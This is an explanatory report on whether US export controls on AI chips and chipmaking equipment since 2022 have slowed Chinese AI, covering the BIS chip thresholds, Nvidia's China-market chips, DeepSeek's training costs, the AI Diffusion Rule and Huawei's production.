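# Have US export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment slowed Chinese AI?

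## The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has rewritten the restrictions several times. Analysts disagree about whether the restrictions have slowed Chinese AI, partly because they interpret the question differently.

An AI chip is a processor built to train AI models or run them once trained. Both jobs consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a chip such as the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, does this with many small arithmetic units working in parallel. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor, holds the model's numbers and feeds them to the arithmetic units. Developers of large models link thousands of these chips in a data centre, where the chips exchange intermediate results as they work.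 Buyers therefore care about three speeds: how fast the chip calculates, how fast its memory delivers data, and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The government's choice of which of these speeds to measure shaped much of the early history of the controls.

The October 2022 rule restricted both chips and chipmaking equipment. The two sets of restrictions work differently and have had different results. Chipmakers print circuits with lithography machines, which project light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer.

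The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a technical definition, and a company needs an export licence to ship a product that fits a definition to a destination the rule covers. For AI chips bound for China, BIS set a "presumption of denial", under which officials refuse applications by default. The requirement also covers many chips made outside the United States, because the Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American jurisdiction to foreign goods produced with American technology or software. Without that rule the controls would have little effect, since factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's chips.

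### The aims, and why chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the first rule, justifies the controls by citing China's use of advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. It also cites "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, which makes it hard for a seller to tell where a product will end up. That helps explain why the bureau restricted sales to the whole country rather than only to listed military buyers.

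BIS officials also described a broader aim. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told exporters that the United States would no longer settle for a relative advantage in foundational technologies such as advanced chips and would try to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The two aims call for different evidence. Outsiders can roughly track a lead in AI by comparing American and Chinese models, but they can see very little of what the Chinese military does with its computers.

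Chips are probably the easiest input to AI development for a government to withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), published about sixteen months after the first rule, sets out the reasoning. Anyone who has data, algorithms or trained models can copy them at almost no cost, and one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. Compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models, comes from physical chips, each of which can be in only one place at a time. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Officials can also measure a chip's capacity and base regulations on it. A handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the most advanced form of lithography, so a government with influence over them can reach most of the world's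 supply.

Sastry and colleagues did not prescribe a policy, and they listed weaknesses in the approach. Better algorithms let developers do more with less compute. Controls give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or design around the rules, and give the target country a reason to build its own supply chain. Some dangerous systems, including specialised military ones, may need little compute. That last point fits poorly with the official aims, because it suggests that a ban on top-end chips holds back large general-purpose models more than it holds back some AI-guided weapons.

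### Four meanings of "effective"

Someone who says that the controls have worked may mean any of four things:

- Chinese firms have fewer AI chips, or worse ones.
- China has less total compute than it would otherwise have had, counting imported chips, domestic chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.
- Chinese models are weaker or arrive later. The usual measure is model lag, the number of months between a US model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it.
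- Chinese developers get the same results at a higher cost in money, electricity or engineers' time.

None of these four claims implies another. A firm that cannot buy the best chip can get the same total compute by buying more of a weaker one, at a higher total cost. A firm short of compute may still release its model on schedule if it finds a more efficient training method. A lag may also have causes unrelated to chips. All four claims depend on a comparison with what Chinese firms would have bought and built without the rules, which nobody can observe.

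### October 2022: two thresholds, and a way under one of them

The first rule defined a restricted chip by two properties, and a chip needed both to require a licence.

One threshold was for processing speed. BIS multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation, and set the threshold at 4,800. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so the multiplication puts speeds at different bit lengths on a common scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

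The other was the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, and the threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. BIS used both measures because it wanted to restrict only the most advanced hardware, and a fast chip with slow connections is less useful for training large models. Training splits one calculation across thousands of chips, and chips that pass results slowly spend part of their time waiting.

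The H100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia rates its chip-to-chip connection at 900 gigabytes per second, and its processing speed was more than three times the threshold. But the rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could make a legal product by getting under either one, and reducing the transfer rate was much the smaller sacrifice. It launched the A800 and the H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the processors as basically identical to the restricted originals, with a lower transfer rate. The H800 also lost performance on 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

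All of this was legal. Until BIS changed the test in October 2023, Chinese companies could buy the A800, which matched the AI processing speed of the A100. For roughly the last seven months of that period, they could also buy the H800, which matched the AI processing speed of the faster H100. One of those companies, DeepSeek, later used H800s to train models that drew worldwide attention. The chip half of the 2022 rule therefore did very little to reduce the total compute Chinese companies could buy while these chips were on sale. It did make linking chips together less efficient, but engineers could reduce that loss with better software.

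### October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

BIS closed this route on 17 October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the text of the second rule, explains that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS deleted the transfer-rate test altogether and kept the processing-speed test, now under the name total processing performance (TPP):

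TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. Manufacturers' data sheets normally count both operations already, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. If a chip has several modes, the highest TPP counts.

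BIS added a second measure, performance density, because designers could have evaded a limit on TPP alone by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If an H100 were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could purchase four times as many. Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic circuits, counting only those made with modern, non-planar transistors and excluding the memory stacks. Cutting a chip into quarters divides TPP and area equally, so the density stays the same and each quarter remains restricted. Putting several small chips on one circuit board does not avoid the TPP limit either, because the TPP of everything on the board is added together.

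CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, offers a plausible account of why BIS did not just lower the speed limit to 1,600. That would have swept in discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips, which the government had no wish to control. Density separates new, efficient designs from old ones. The result, for data-centre chips going to China, was a scheme with three outcomes:

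| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |
| anything lower | | none under this test |

Once notified, the government has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead or needs a licence. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt from the test if their TPP is below 4,800. Those with a higher TPP need only advance notice, and they included the RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card.

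The October 2023 rule also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, by CSET's count, and required a licence to sell restricted chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Those companies could still rent time on such chips from a foreign cloud provider.

### The H100, H800 and H20 in numbers

Nvidia lists the main data-centre version of the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure includes a speedup from sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, but the rule excludes this speedup. Without it, the speed is half as high, 1,979 trillion, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The TPP is the same at 16 bits, because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long.

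The H800 has the same TPP, 15,832, because Nvidia had not reduced its AI processing speed. Without the transfer-rate test, the chip was at more than three times the limit.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, gave up processing speed instead. Its TPP follows from two ratios that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated. The B300, Nvidia's fastest chip of 2025, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the fastest chip the 2022 test left unrestricted, which would match the H800 and H100 in speed. The H100 therefore has about 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 (23.6 divided by 3.54). Since the H100's TPP is 15,832, the H20's is roughly 2,375.

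Nvidia deliberately set that number just under 2,400. At 2,400, a chip needs a density below 1.6 to avoid the notice requirement, but just under 2,400 it needs only a density below 3.2. A chip with the H20's speed stays below 3.2 if its logic covers more than about 742 square millimetres. Nvidia used the full-sized die of the H100 generation, about 814 square millimetres, which gives the H20 a density of 2.9. The same die running at the H100's speed has a density of 19.4. The October 2023 rule therefore did not restrict the H20, and Washington did not require a licence for it until April 2025.

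| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 1 | restricted | restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 1 | unrestricted | restricted |
| H20 | about 2,375 | about 0.15 | unrestricted | unrestricted |

The third column shows how analysts add up different chips. An H100-equivalent is the amount of compute with the same rated speed as one H100, so a data centre with 100,000 H20s holds about 15,000 H100-equivalents. To match one H100, a buyer can install six or seven H20s, but this takes more hardware, more electricity and more connections between chips. According to figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues, a dollar spent on B300s buys about five times as much rated speed as a dollar spent on H20s. In this case, worse chips mainly raise a firm's costs, at least if it can obtain enough of them.

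The thresholds are also fixed, while chips keep getting faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years. The H20 was 6.7 times slower than the H100 and, with no change to the thresholds, 23.6 times slower than the best American chip of 2025. Fixed thresholds therefore become more restrictive over time, as long as China has no comparable chips from other sources.

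For one important job, though, the H20 was a better chip than its TPP suggests. Neither rule limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which HBM delivers data to the processor. The 2022 transfer-rate test explicitly excluded traffic to "volatile memories", which include HBM, and the 2023 formula has no term for memory. Nvidia could therefore cut the H20's arithmetic speed and still give it fast memory, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35 for the H100.

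This matters most when a model is answering users. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the simplest case the chip must read all of the model's numbers from memory for each token. The H100 can read a 70-gigabyte model at most 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times, so the H20 has a higher maximum speed for a single user. Serving many users at once favours the H100 more, because each reading of the memory then supports many calculations. Training also depends heavily on arithmetic. The 6.7-fold gap in arithmetic speed is therefore a fair first estimate of how much slower the H20 was for a Chinese company that wanted to train a model, but it seriously overstates the disadvantage for one that mainly wanted to run it.

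## DeepSeek and the AI Diffusion Rule, 2024 to May 2025

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company based in Hangzhou, released V3, a language model that came close to the best American models. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800 chips and put the cost of the training run at $5.6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of the American policy research organisation RAND, reports that R1 cost users about 4% as much as o1, OpenAI's comparable model. It also reports that technology stocks plunged in reaction and that some commentators concluded the export controls had backfired.

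### What the published costs cover

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the arithmetic behind the $5.6 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with every chip running, and multiplied the hours by an assumed rental price of $2. The result is what it would have cost to rent the chips for one successful run at that price. DeepSeek noted that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of the chips outside the two months of the run. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, outside estimates for the whole V3 project run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The width of that range mainly reflects how little outsiders know about the project's cost.

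DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost later in 2025, when Nature published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained a first version, R1-Zero, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, then trained R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. It used another 5,000 chip-hours to prepare example answers. At $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to roughly $294,000. But R1 was built on V3, which had already cost about $6 million, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out. The two costs combined are still far below the tens of millions of dollars that rival models reportedly cost.

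The low figure for the run itself is plausible. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This design is called a mixture of experts. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many.

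*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) compares DeepSeek's figures for V3 with scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the compute it needs. The formulas predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek had engineered V3 well, but the scaling laws still applied, so a developer with more chips could expect to train a better model by the same methods.

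### Did the shortage of chips backfire?

Critics argue that a firm that can't buy more chips has a strong reason to get more out of the ones it has. In their view, its engineers look for efficiency gains that a competitor with more chips might not bother with, and each gain makes the ban matter less. If the firm then publishes its models, as DeepSeek does, the gains spread throughout the Chinese industry.

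Some evidence supports the first step. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on saving compute, for example by compressing models and adapting them to new tasks with little compute. Chinese developers also turned to open models. Around major US policy events, copying of language-model code rose by 0.143 copies per repository per week for projects associated with China, against 0.012 for projects associated with the United States. Jin and colleagues present these findings as associations. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first chip rule, which alone would have changed what Chinese researchers worked on.

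Lin and Heim's strongest reply was that V3 is weak evidence about whether working controls would fail, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which an error in the 2022 rule had left legal. The H800 calculates as fast as the banned H100, so DeepSeek did not have to make up for slower processing on each chip. Under the 2023 rule it would have had to buy H20s, which are 6.7 times slower. To finish V3 in the same 57 days, it would have needed about 13,700 of them, not counting any loss from linking so many more chips together. This would have been awkward, but a large Chinese company could have managed it, since the H20 remained legal until April 2025. The tighter rule would probably have made V3 more expensive without preventing it.

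They also point out that DeepSeek already owned a cluster of 10,000 A100s, bought before the controls began. The number is uncertain, and Heim gave it as a reported 20,000 in an interview, ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. But DeepSeek confirms that it used A100s for smaller experiments in preparation for R1. Scarcity may motivate engineers to look for efficient methods, but they need chips to find out which ones work. The stockpile supplied the chips for these trial runs, which the published costs omit.

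Their claim that efficiency rises everywhere is also correct, since American companies keep releasing smaller and cheaper models too. They go too far when they add that start-ups would lead the field if less compute produced better innovation. Start-ups are also short of money and staff, and a critic needs to claim only that scarcity redirects research.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, named "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's main constraint. He was in a position to know, and his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls helped DeepSeek. It is less clear that the embargo was the main constraint on Chinese industry as a whole. In the same ChinaTalk interview, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, noted that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States. Apart from ByteDance, the large Chinese technology companies had also not raised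 their investment as steadily as Google or Microsoft had. Both suggest that weak demand, as well as the ban, was limiting Chinese computing capacity at the time.

### How fast the need for compute falls

Lin and Heim compare DeepSeek's savings with a long trend. They write that over twelve years, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. They put the total reduction at about 262,000-fold, which is 18 halvings (2¹⁸).

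The eight months match an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024). The paper fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the gains from better methods from the gains from larger training runs. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. Over twelve years, that interval corresponds to a reduction of anywhere from about 1,100-fold to about 4 billion-fold, so the 262,000 figure is very uncertain.

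Most later estimates are faster than a halving every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold reduction a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites newer work by Ho and colleagues that estimates about 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median around 10, but describes the method as "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end, and considers only the fall in compute needed to reach an existing level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the yearly reduction is several-fold and possibly tenfold or more.

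How long the controls can delay Chinese developers depends heavily on which estimate is used. Suppose a Chinese developer can use a tenth as much compute for a training run as its American rival and learns of each improvement at the same time. It can match the rival's current model once the compute needed to train such a model has fallen tenfold, which takes about 3.3 halvings.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Halving time | Time to make up a tenfold gap |
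|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times | 8.4 months | 28 months |
| Later work cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 times | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | 2 months | 7 months |

The newer figures strengthen Lin and Heim's claim that DeepSeek's savings were part of a general trend. They also weaken the case for the controls, because the same chip shortage delays a Chinese model by 7 to 15 months on the faster estimates, compared with more than two years on the slowest.

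These calculations assume a better algorithm helps everyone equally, which may be wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations each reduced the compute needed only a little, and together by less than tenfold. The large reductions came from two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

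Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more compute, which supports Lin and Heim's point that American firms gain most from a new method. However, the largest models Gundlach's team tested had only about 29 million parameters, so the results for modern systems are extrapolations. DeepSeek also trains at a large enough scale to get most of these gains. Universities and small companies are at a greater disadvantage.

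### Faster rules, chips for running models, and more engineers

Lin and Heim wanted the controls tightened, and each of their proposals addressed a specific failure. The first was that the Commerce Department acted too slowly. By their account, it recognised its H800 mistake a month after issuing the October 2022 rule but did not correct it until October 2023. There was a similar delay with high-bandwidth memory. News of a planned ban came out in July 2024, but the ban did not follow until December, and Chinese firms stockpiled in the meantime.

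Lin and Heim also asked for controls on chips suited to running models, especially the H20, which has fast memory. Reasoning models had made this more urgent. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim gave the example of a model that used to answer in one second and now takes ten. Other users can't use the chips during that time, so a country needs far more chips to serve the same number of people. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 about ten weeks after Lin and Heim's article.

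Lin and Heim's last proposal was to give BIS a larger budget and more staff who understand chip hardware. Such staff might have noticed before the first rule came out that chipmakers could get a chip under its threshold by cutting the transfer rate. They would have made less difference in the year that followed, since by Lin and Heim's own account the department already knew about the problem.

### Heim's case for total compute

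In April 2025 Heim defended the controls on different grounds. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that this would not mean the controls had failed. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models, so a country with much less compute in total can still concentrate enough of it on a few important runs. Heim compares such a country to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can make one excellent product but can't make many or sell them widely.

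Heim put the American share of total compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. A larger share lets a country serve more users, run more experiments, support more companies at the frontier and sell more AI services abroad. Heim compares AI systems in operation to workers, whose number depends on how many chips a country has. The advantage may also compound, because a developer that can serve ten million users earns more revenue and gathers more data than one that can serve a million, and can spend the revenue on chips for its next model.

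The article gives a figure of "roughly 10 times more compute capacity", but 77 divided by 12 is 6.4. More importantly, the ratio doesn't measure the effect of the controls. American companies were also investing far more than Chinese ones, which Miller attributed partly to doubts about demand and to Beijing's earlier crackdown on the technology industry, so some of the gap would exist without any export rule. If Heim's argument is right, the controls should first cause a shortage of capacity for serving users, and only later, as training runs grow, affect the quality of the best models. Heim estimated that a Chinese company might need 300,000 of Huawei's best chips to match a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s.

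The forecast of parity was too optimistic about Chinese models, at least for difficult cybersecurity work. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed it together. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the results. On 41 tasks that involved attacking known flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The best closed American models, whose developers keep the parameters private, did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 got through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not see the full difference. Kimi K3 still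 beat every earlier open model on the browser tasks. A model can also trail badly on these tests but be close on others.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before R1 came out, the Biden administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, to address some of the failures that Lin and Heim described. Chinese buyers were obtaining chips through third countries and building data centres abroad. The United States had extended its controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. The rule replaced this country-by-country approach with rules for the whole world.

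The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* gives the number of favoured allies as 18.

| Countries | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| United States and 18 close allies | almost no restrictions |
| Most other countries | caps, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centres |
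| China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo | existing ban continues |

Each country in the middle group could import up to 50,000 H100-equivalents (about 790 million TPP, the unit used in the 2023 rule) from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. A company could also buy up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. Officials meant this exemption for research and small businesses, but a smuggler with ten shell companies could have used it to buy 17,000 a year.

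Large data-centre operators could avoid the country caps by obtaining one of two authorisations described in a White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A company based in the United States or a close ally could become a "universal" verified end user if it met security standards, and could then place up to 7% of its worldwide AI compute in any one middle-group country and up to 25% across the group. A company based anywhere outside the countries of concern could apply for "national" status and buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. As BIS explained in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips under either authorisation did not count towards a country's cap. The rule therefore limited who could run a very large data centre, and under what security, more than how many chips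 a country could have.

The rule also restricted model weights, which are a trained model's parameters. Anyone who copies the weights can use the model without having the chips needed to train it. Companies could not store the weights of the most advanced closed models in embargoed countries, and could export them only to firms based in the favoured group. The control did not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, and DeepSeek published R1 as an open model seven days after the rule's announcement.

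BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply, until 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The department promised a replacement and ordered its officials not to enforce the rule, but it had not yet formally repealed it, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted. The caps never took effect, so nobody knows how many chips they would have kept from China.

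### Shipments to Malaysia, and the objections

Malaysia's imports in the months before the deadline offer some evidence of how buyers responded to the prospect of the rule. According to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), which draws on Taiwanese trade data, Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of graphics processors, the category that includes Nvidia's AI chips, in April 2025. That was nearly seven times the monthly average for 2024. Imports for January to April came to $6.45 billion, more than the $4.88 billion imported in all of 2024.

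At least three things could explain the surge. Malaysian data-centre operators may have wanted to build before the caps applied, traders may have been sending chips on to China, or factories in Malaysia may have been processing hardware for other markets. The trade figures can't separate these explanations. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* warns that the customs codes for computer systems do not distinguish an AI server from a cheap laptop. The timing fits a rush to beat the deadline. If that is what happened, giving 120 days' notice repeated the mistake that had let Chinese firms stockpile memory.

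Supporters of the rule had warned of something similar. The AI developer Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, told the US government that delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. The Washington security think tank CNAS (2025) thought even short pauses could lead to stockpiling. In July 2025, Malaysia acted on its own. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, Malaysia required exporters to notify its government 30 days before any shipment that might involve a restricted activity, and its trade ministry said the aim was to stop the circumvention of US controls.

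Allies and industry objected mostly to the list of favoured countries. Oracle complained in *America Last Relegating US National Security to Leading from Behind* (2025) that the rule treated Israel like Yemen, and that Poland and Switzerland had been dropped from the list between a leaked draft and the final text. Oracle sells cloud computing worldwide and stood to lose business, but governments, including those of India and Israel, raised the same complaint. The dispute could have directly weakened the controls on China, because the United States depends on other countries to restrict chipmaking equipment and police smuggling.

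The Carnegie Endowment analysis, published five days before the withdrawal, proposed keeping the three groups but moving the whole European Union, Israel and Switzerland into the favoured one. It also proposed raising India's cap and dropping the 7% limit, on the grounds that the limit added little to security. The licence-free allowance would have fallen from 1,700 H100-equivalents to about 300, then doubled each year for three years as chips improved. In the first year, a smuggler would have needed nearly six times as many shell companies to obtain the same number of chips.

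## Equipment controls, Huawei's chips and Nvidia's sales to China, to 2026

A Chinese company that can't import an AI chip can buy one made in China, if Chinese factories can make enough. The equipment controls in the October 2022 rule were meant to keep those factories behind. They required a licence to supply American tools to Chinese plants that make advanced processors or memory, and barred Americans from servicing those plants without permission. Processors counted as advanced if they were made with the 16- or 14-nanometre generation of manufacturing technology or a later one. Later generations have smaller numbers and pack transistors more densely.

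The United States could not enforce this alone, because the most important machines come from its allies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government had kept them out of China since 2019. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. That September, the Netherlands began requiring licences for the better of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that uses light of a much longer wavelength.

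Chinese factories bought heavily in the meantime. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML attributed part of the jump to late deliveries of old orders.

### Density, die size and yield

A factory without EUV machines can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times through different masks, but every extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses this method. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in a 2026 study of Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million.

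Huawei can make up for low transistor density with a larger die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield, or share of dies that work, is e^(−D × A), where D is defects per unit of area and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies and 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies. Actual yields are probably higher, since manufacturers can switch off the faulty part of a die and still sell the chip.

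Huawei's designs reflect this trade-off. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies of about 665 square millimetres, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 combines two of about 400. On the figures above, the smaller dies have twice the yield, and more of them fit on each wafer. But by the measure in the US rules, the 950 has only about 50% of the rated speed of an H100, while the 910C has about 80%. The 950 does handle 8-bit numbers natively, which the 910C does not. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei chose smaller dies because it now depends on SMIC, whereas many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC.

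### The dies from TSMC and the stockpiled memory

US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. Huawei got around them in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024, after analysts took apart a Huawei product and found a TSMC die inside. Government officials told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. That is enough for 1 million of Huawei's 910C chips, or 800,000 if a fifth fail during packaging, the step that joins dies and memory into one unit. Counting each 910C as 0.8 of an H100, those 800,000 chips are equivalent to about 640,000 H100s. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless an approved company vouches for it.

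Those dies were of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which came mostly from South Korea. BIS restricted HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024, about five months after news of the plan got out. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms accumulated roughly 13 million stacks before the ban. A 910C uses eight, so the stockpile could supply 1.6 million chips, or 1.3 million after packaging losses. Those 1.3 million chips would provide about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's expected output for all of 2026. This compute overlaps with the compute from TSMC's dies, because each chip needs both parts.

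The two episodes make the equipment controls harder to judge. Huawei's output in 2025 was weak evidence of what Chinese factories could do, because foreign suppliers had made many of the components that are hardest to make.

### From 1.5 million chips to 4% of Nvidia's compute

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production by adding up its sources of memory and matching each source to the chips that could use it. Only one model, the 950PR, does without HBM. It uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory, which suits it to reading a user's prompt, a task that depends mostly on arithmetic. The faster 950DT writes the answer. With the chips' speeds rounded, the estimate works out as follows:

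| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| 910C | stockpiled, eked out with smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | | about 880,000 |

Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips average 3.9 H100-equivalents each, for a total of 23 million. Huawei's total is 880,000, or 3.8% of Nvidia's, because it makes about a quarter as many chips and each has roughly a seventh of the speed. At the extremes of the study's confidence intervals, the share reaches only 6%.

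The total of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei expected, according to the Wall Street Journal. The breakdown is less certain, because Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and it calls that part highly speculative. Rated speed also overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because its software makes poorer use of the hardware. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. The 4% figure also compares two companies rather than two countries, since Nvidia sells worldwide and China has other chip designers.

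High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the bottleneck for Huawei's chip production. The study projects that the stockpile will run out during 2026, leaving Huawei dependent on smuggling and on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and XMC. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as those two can supply to Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so it could produce nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028 the study projects that Nvidia will have 11 times as much memory and 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, so Huawei would produce around 1% as much compute as Nvidia.

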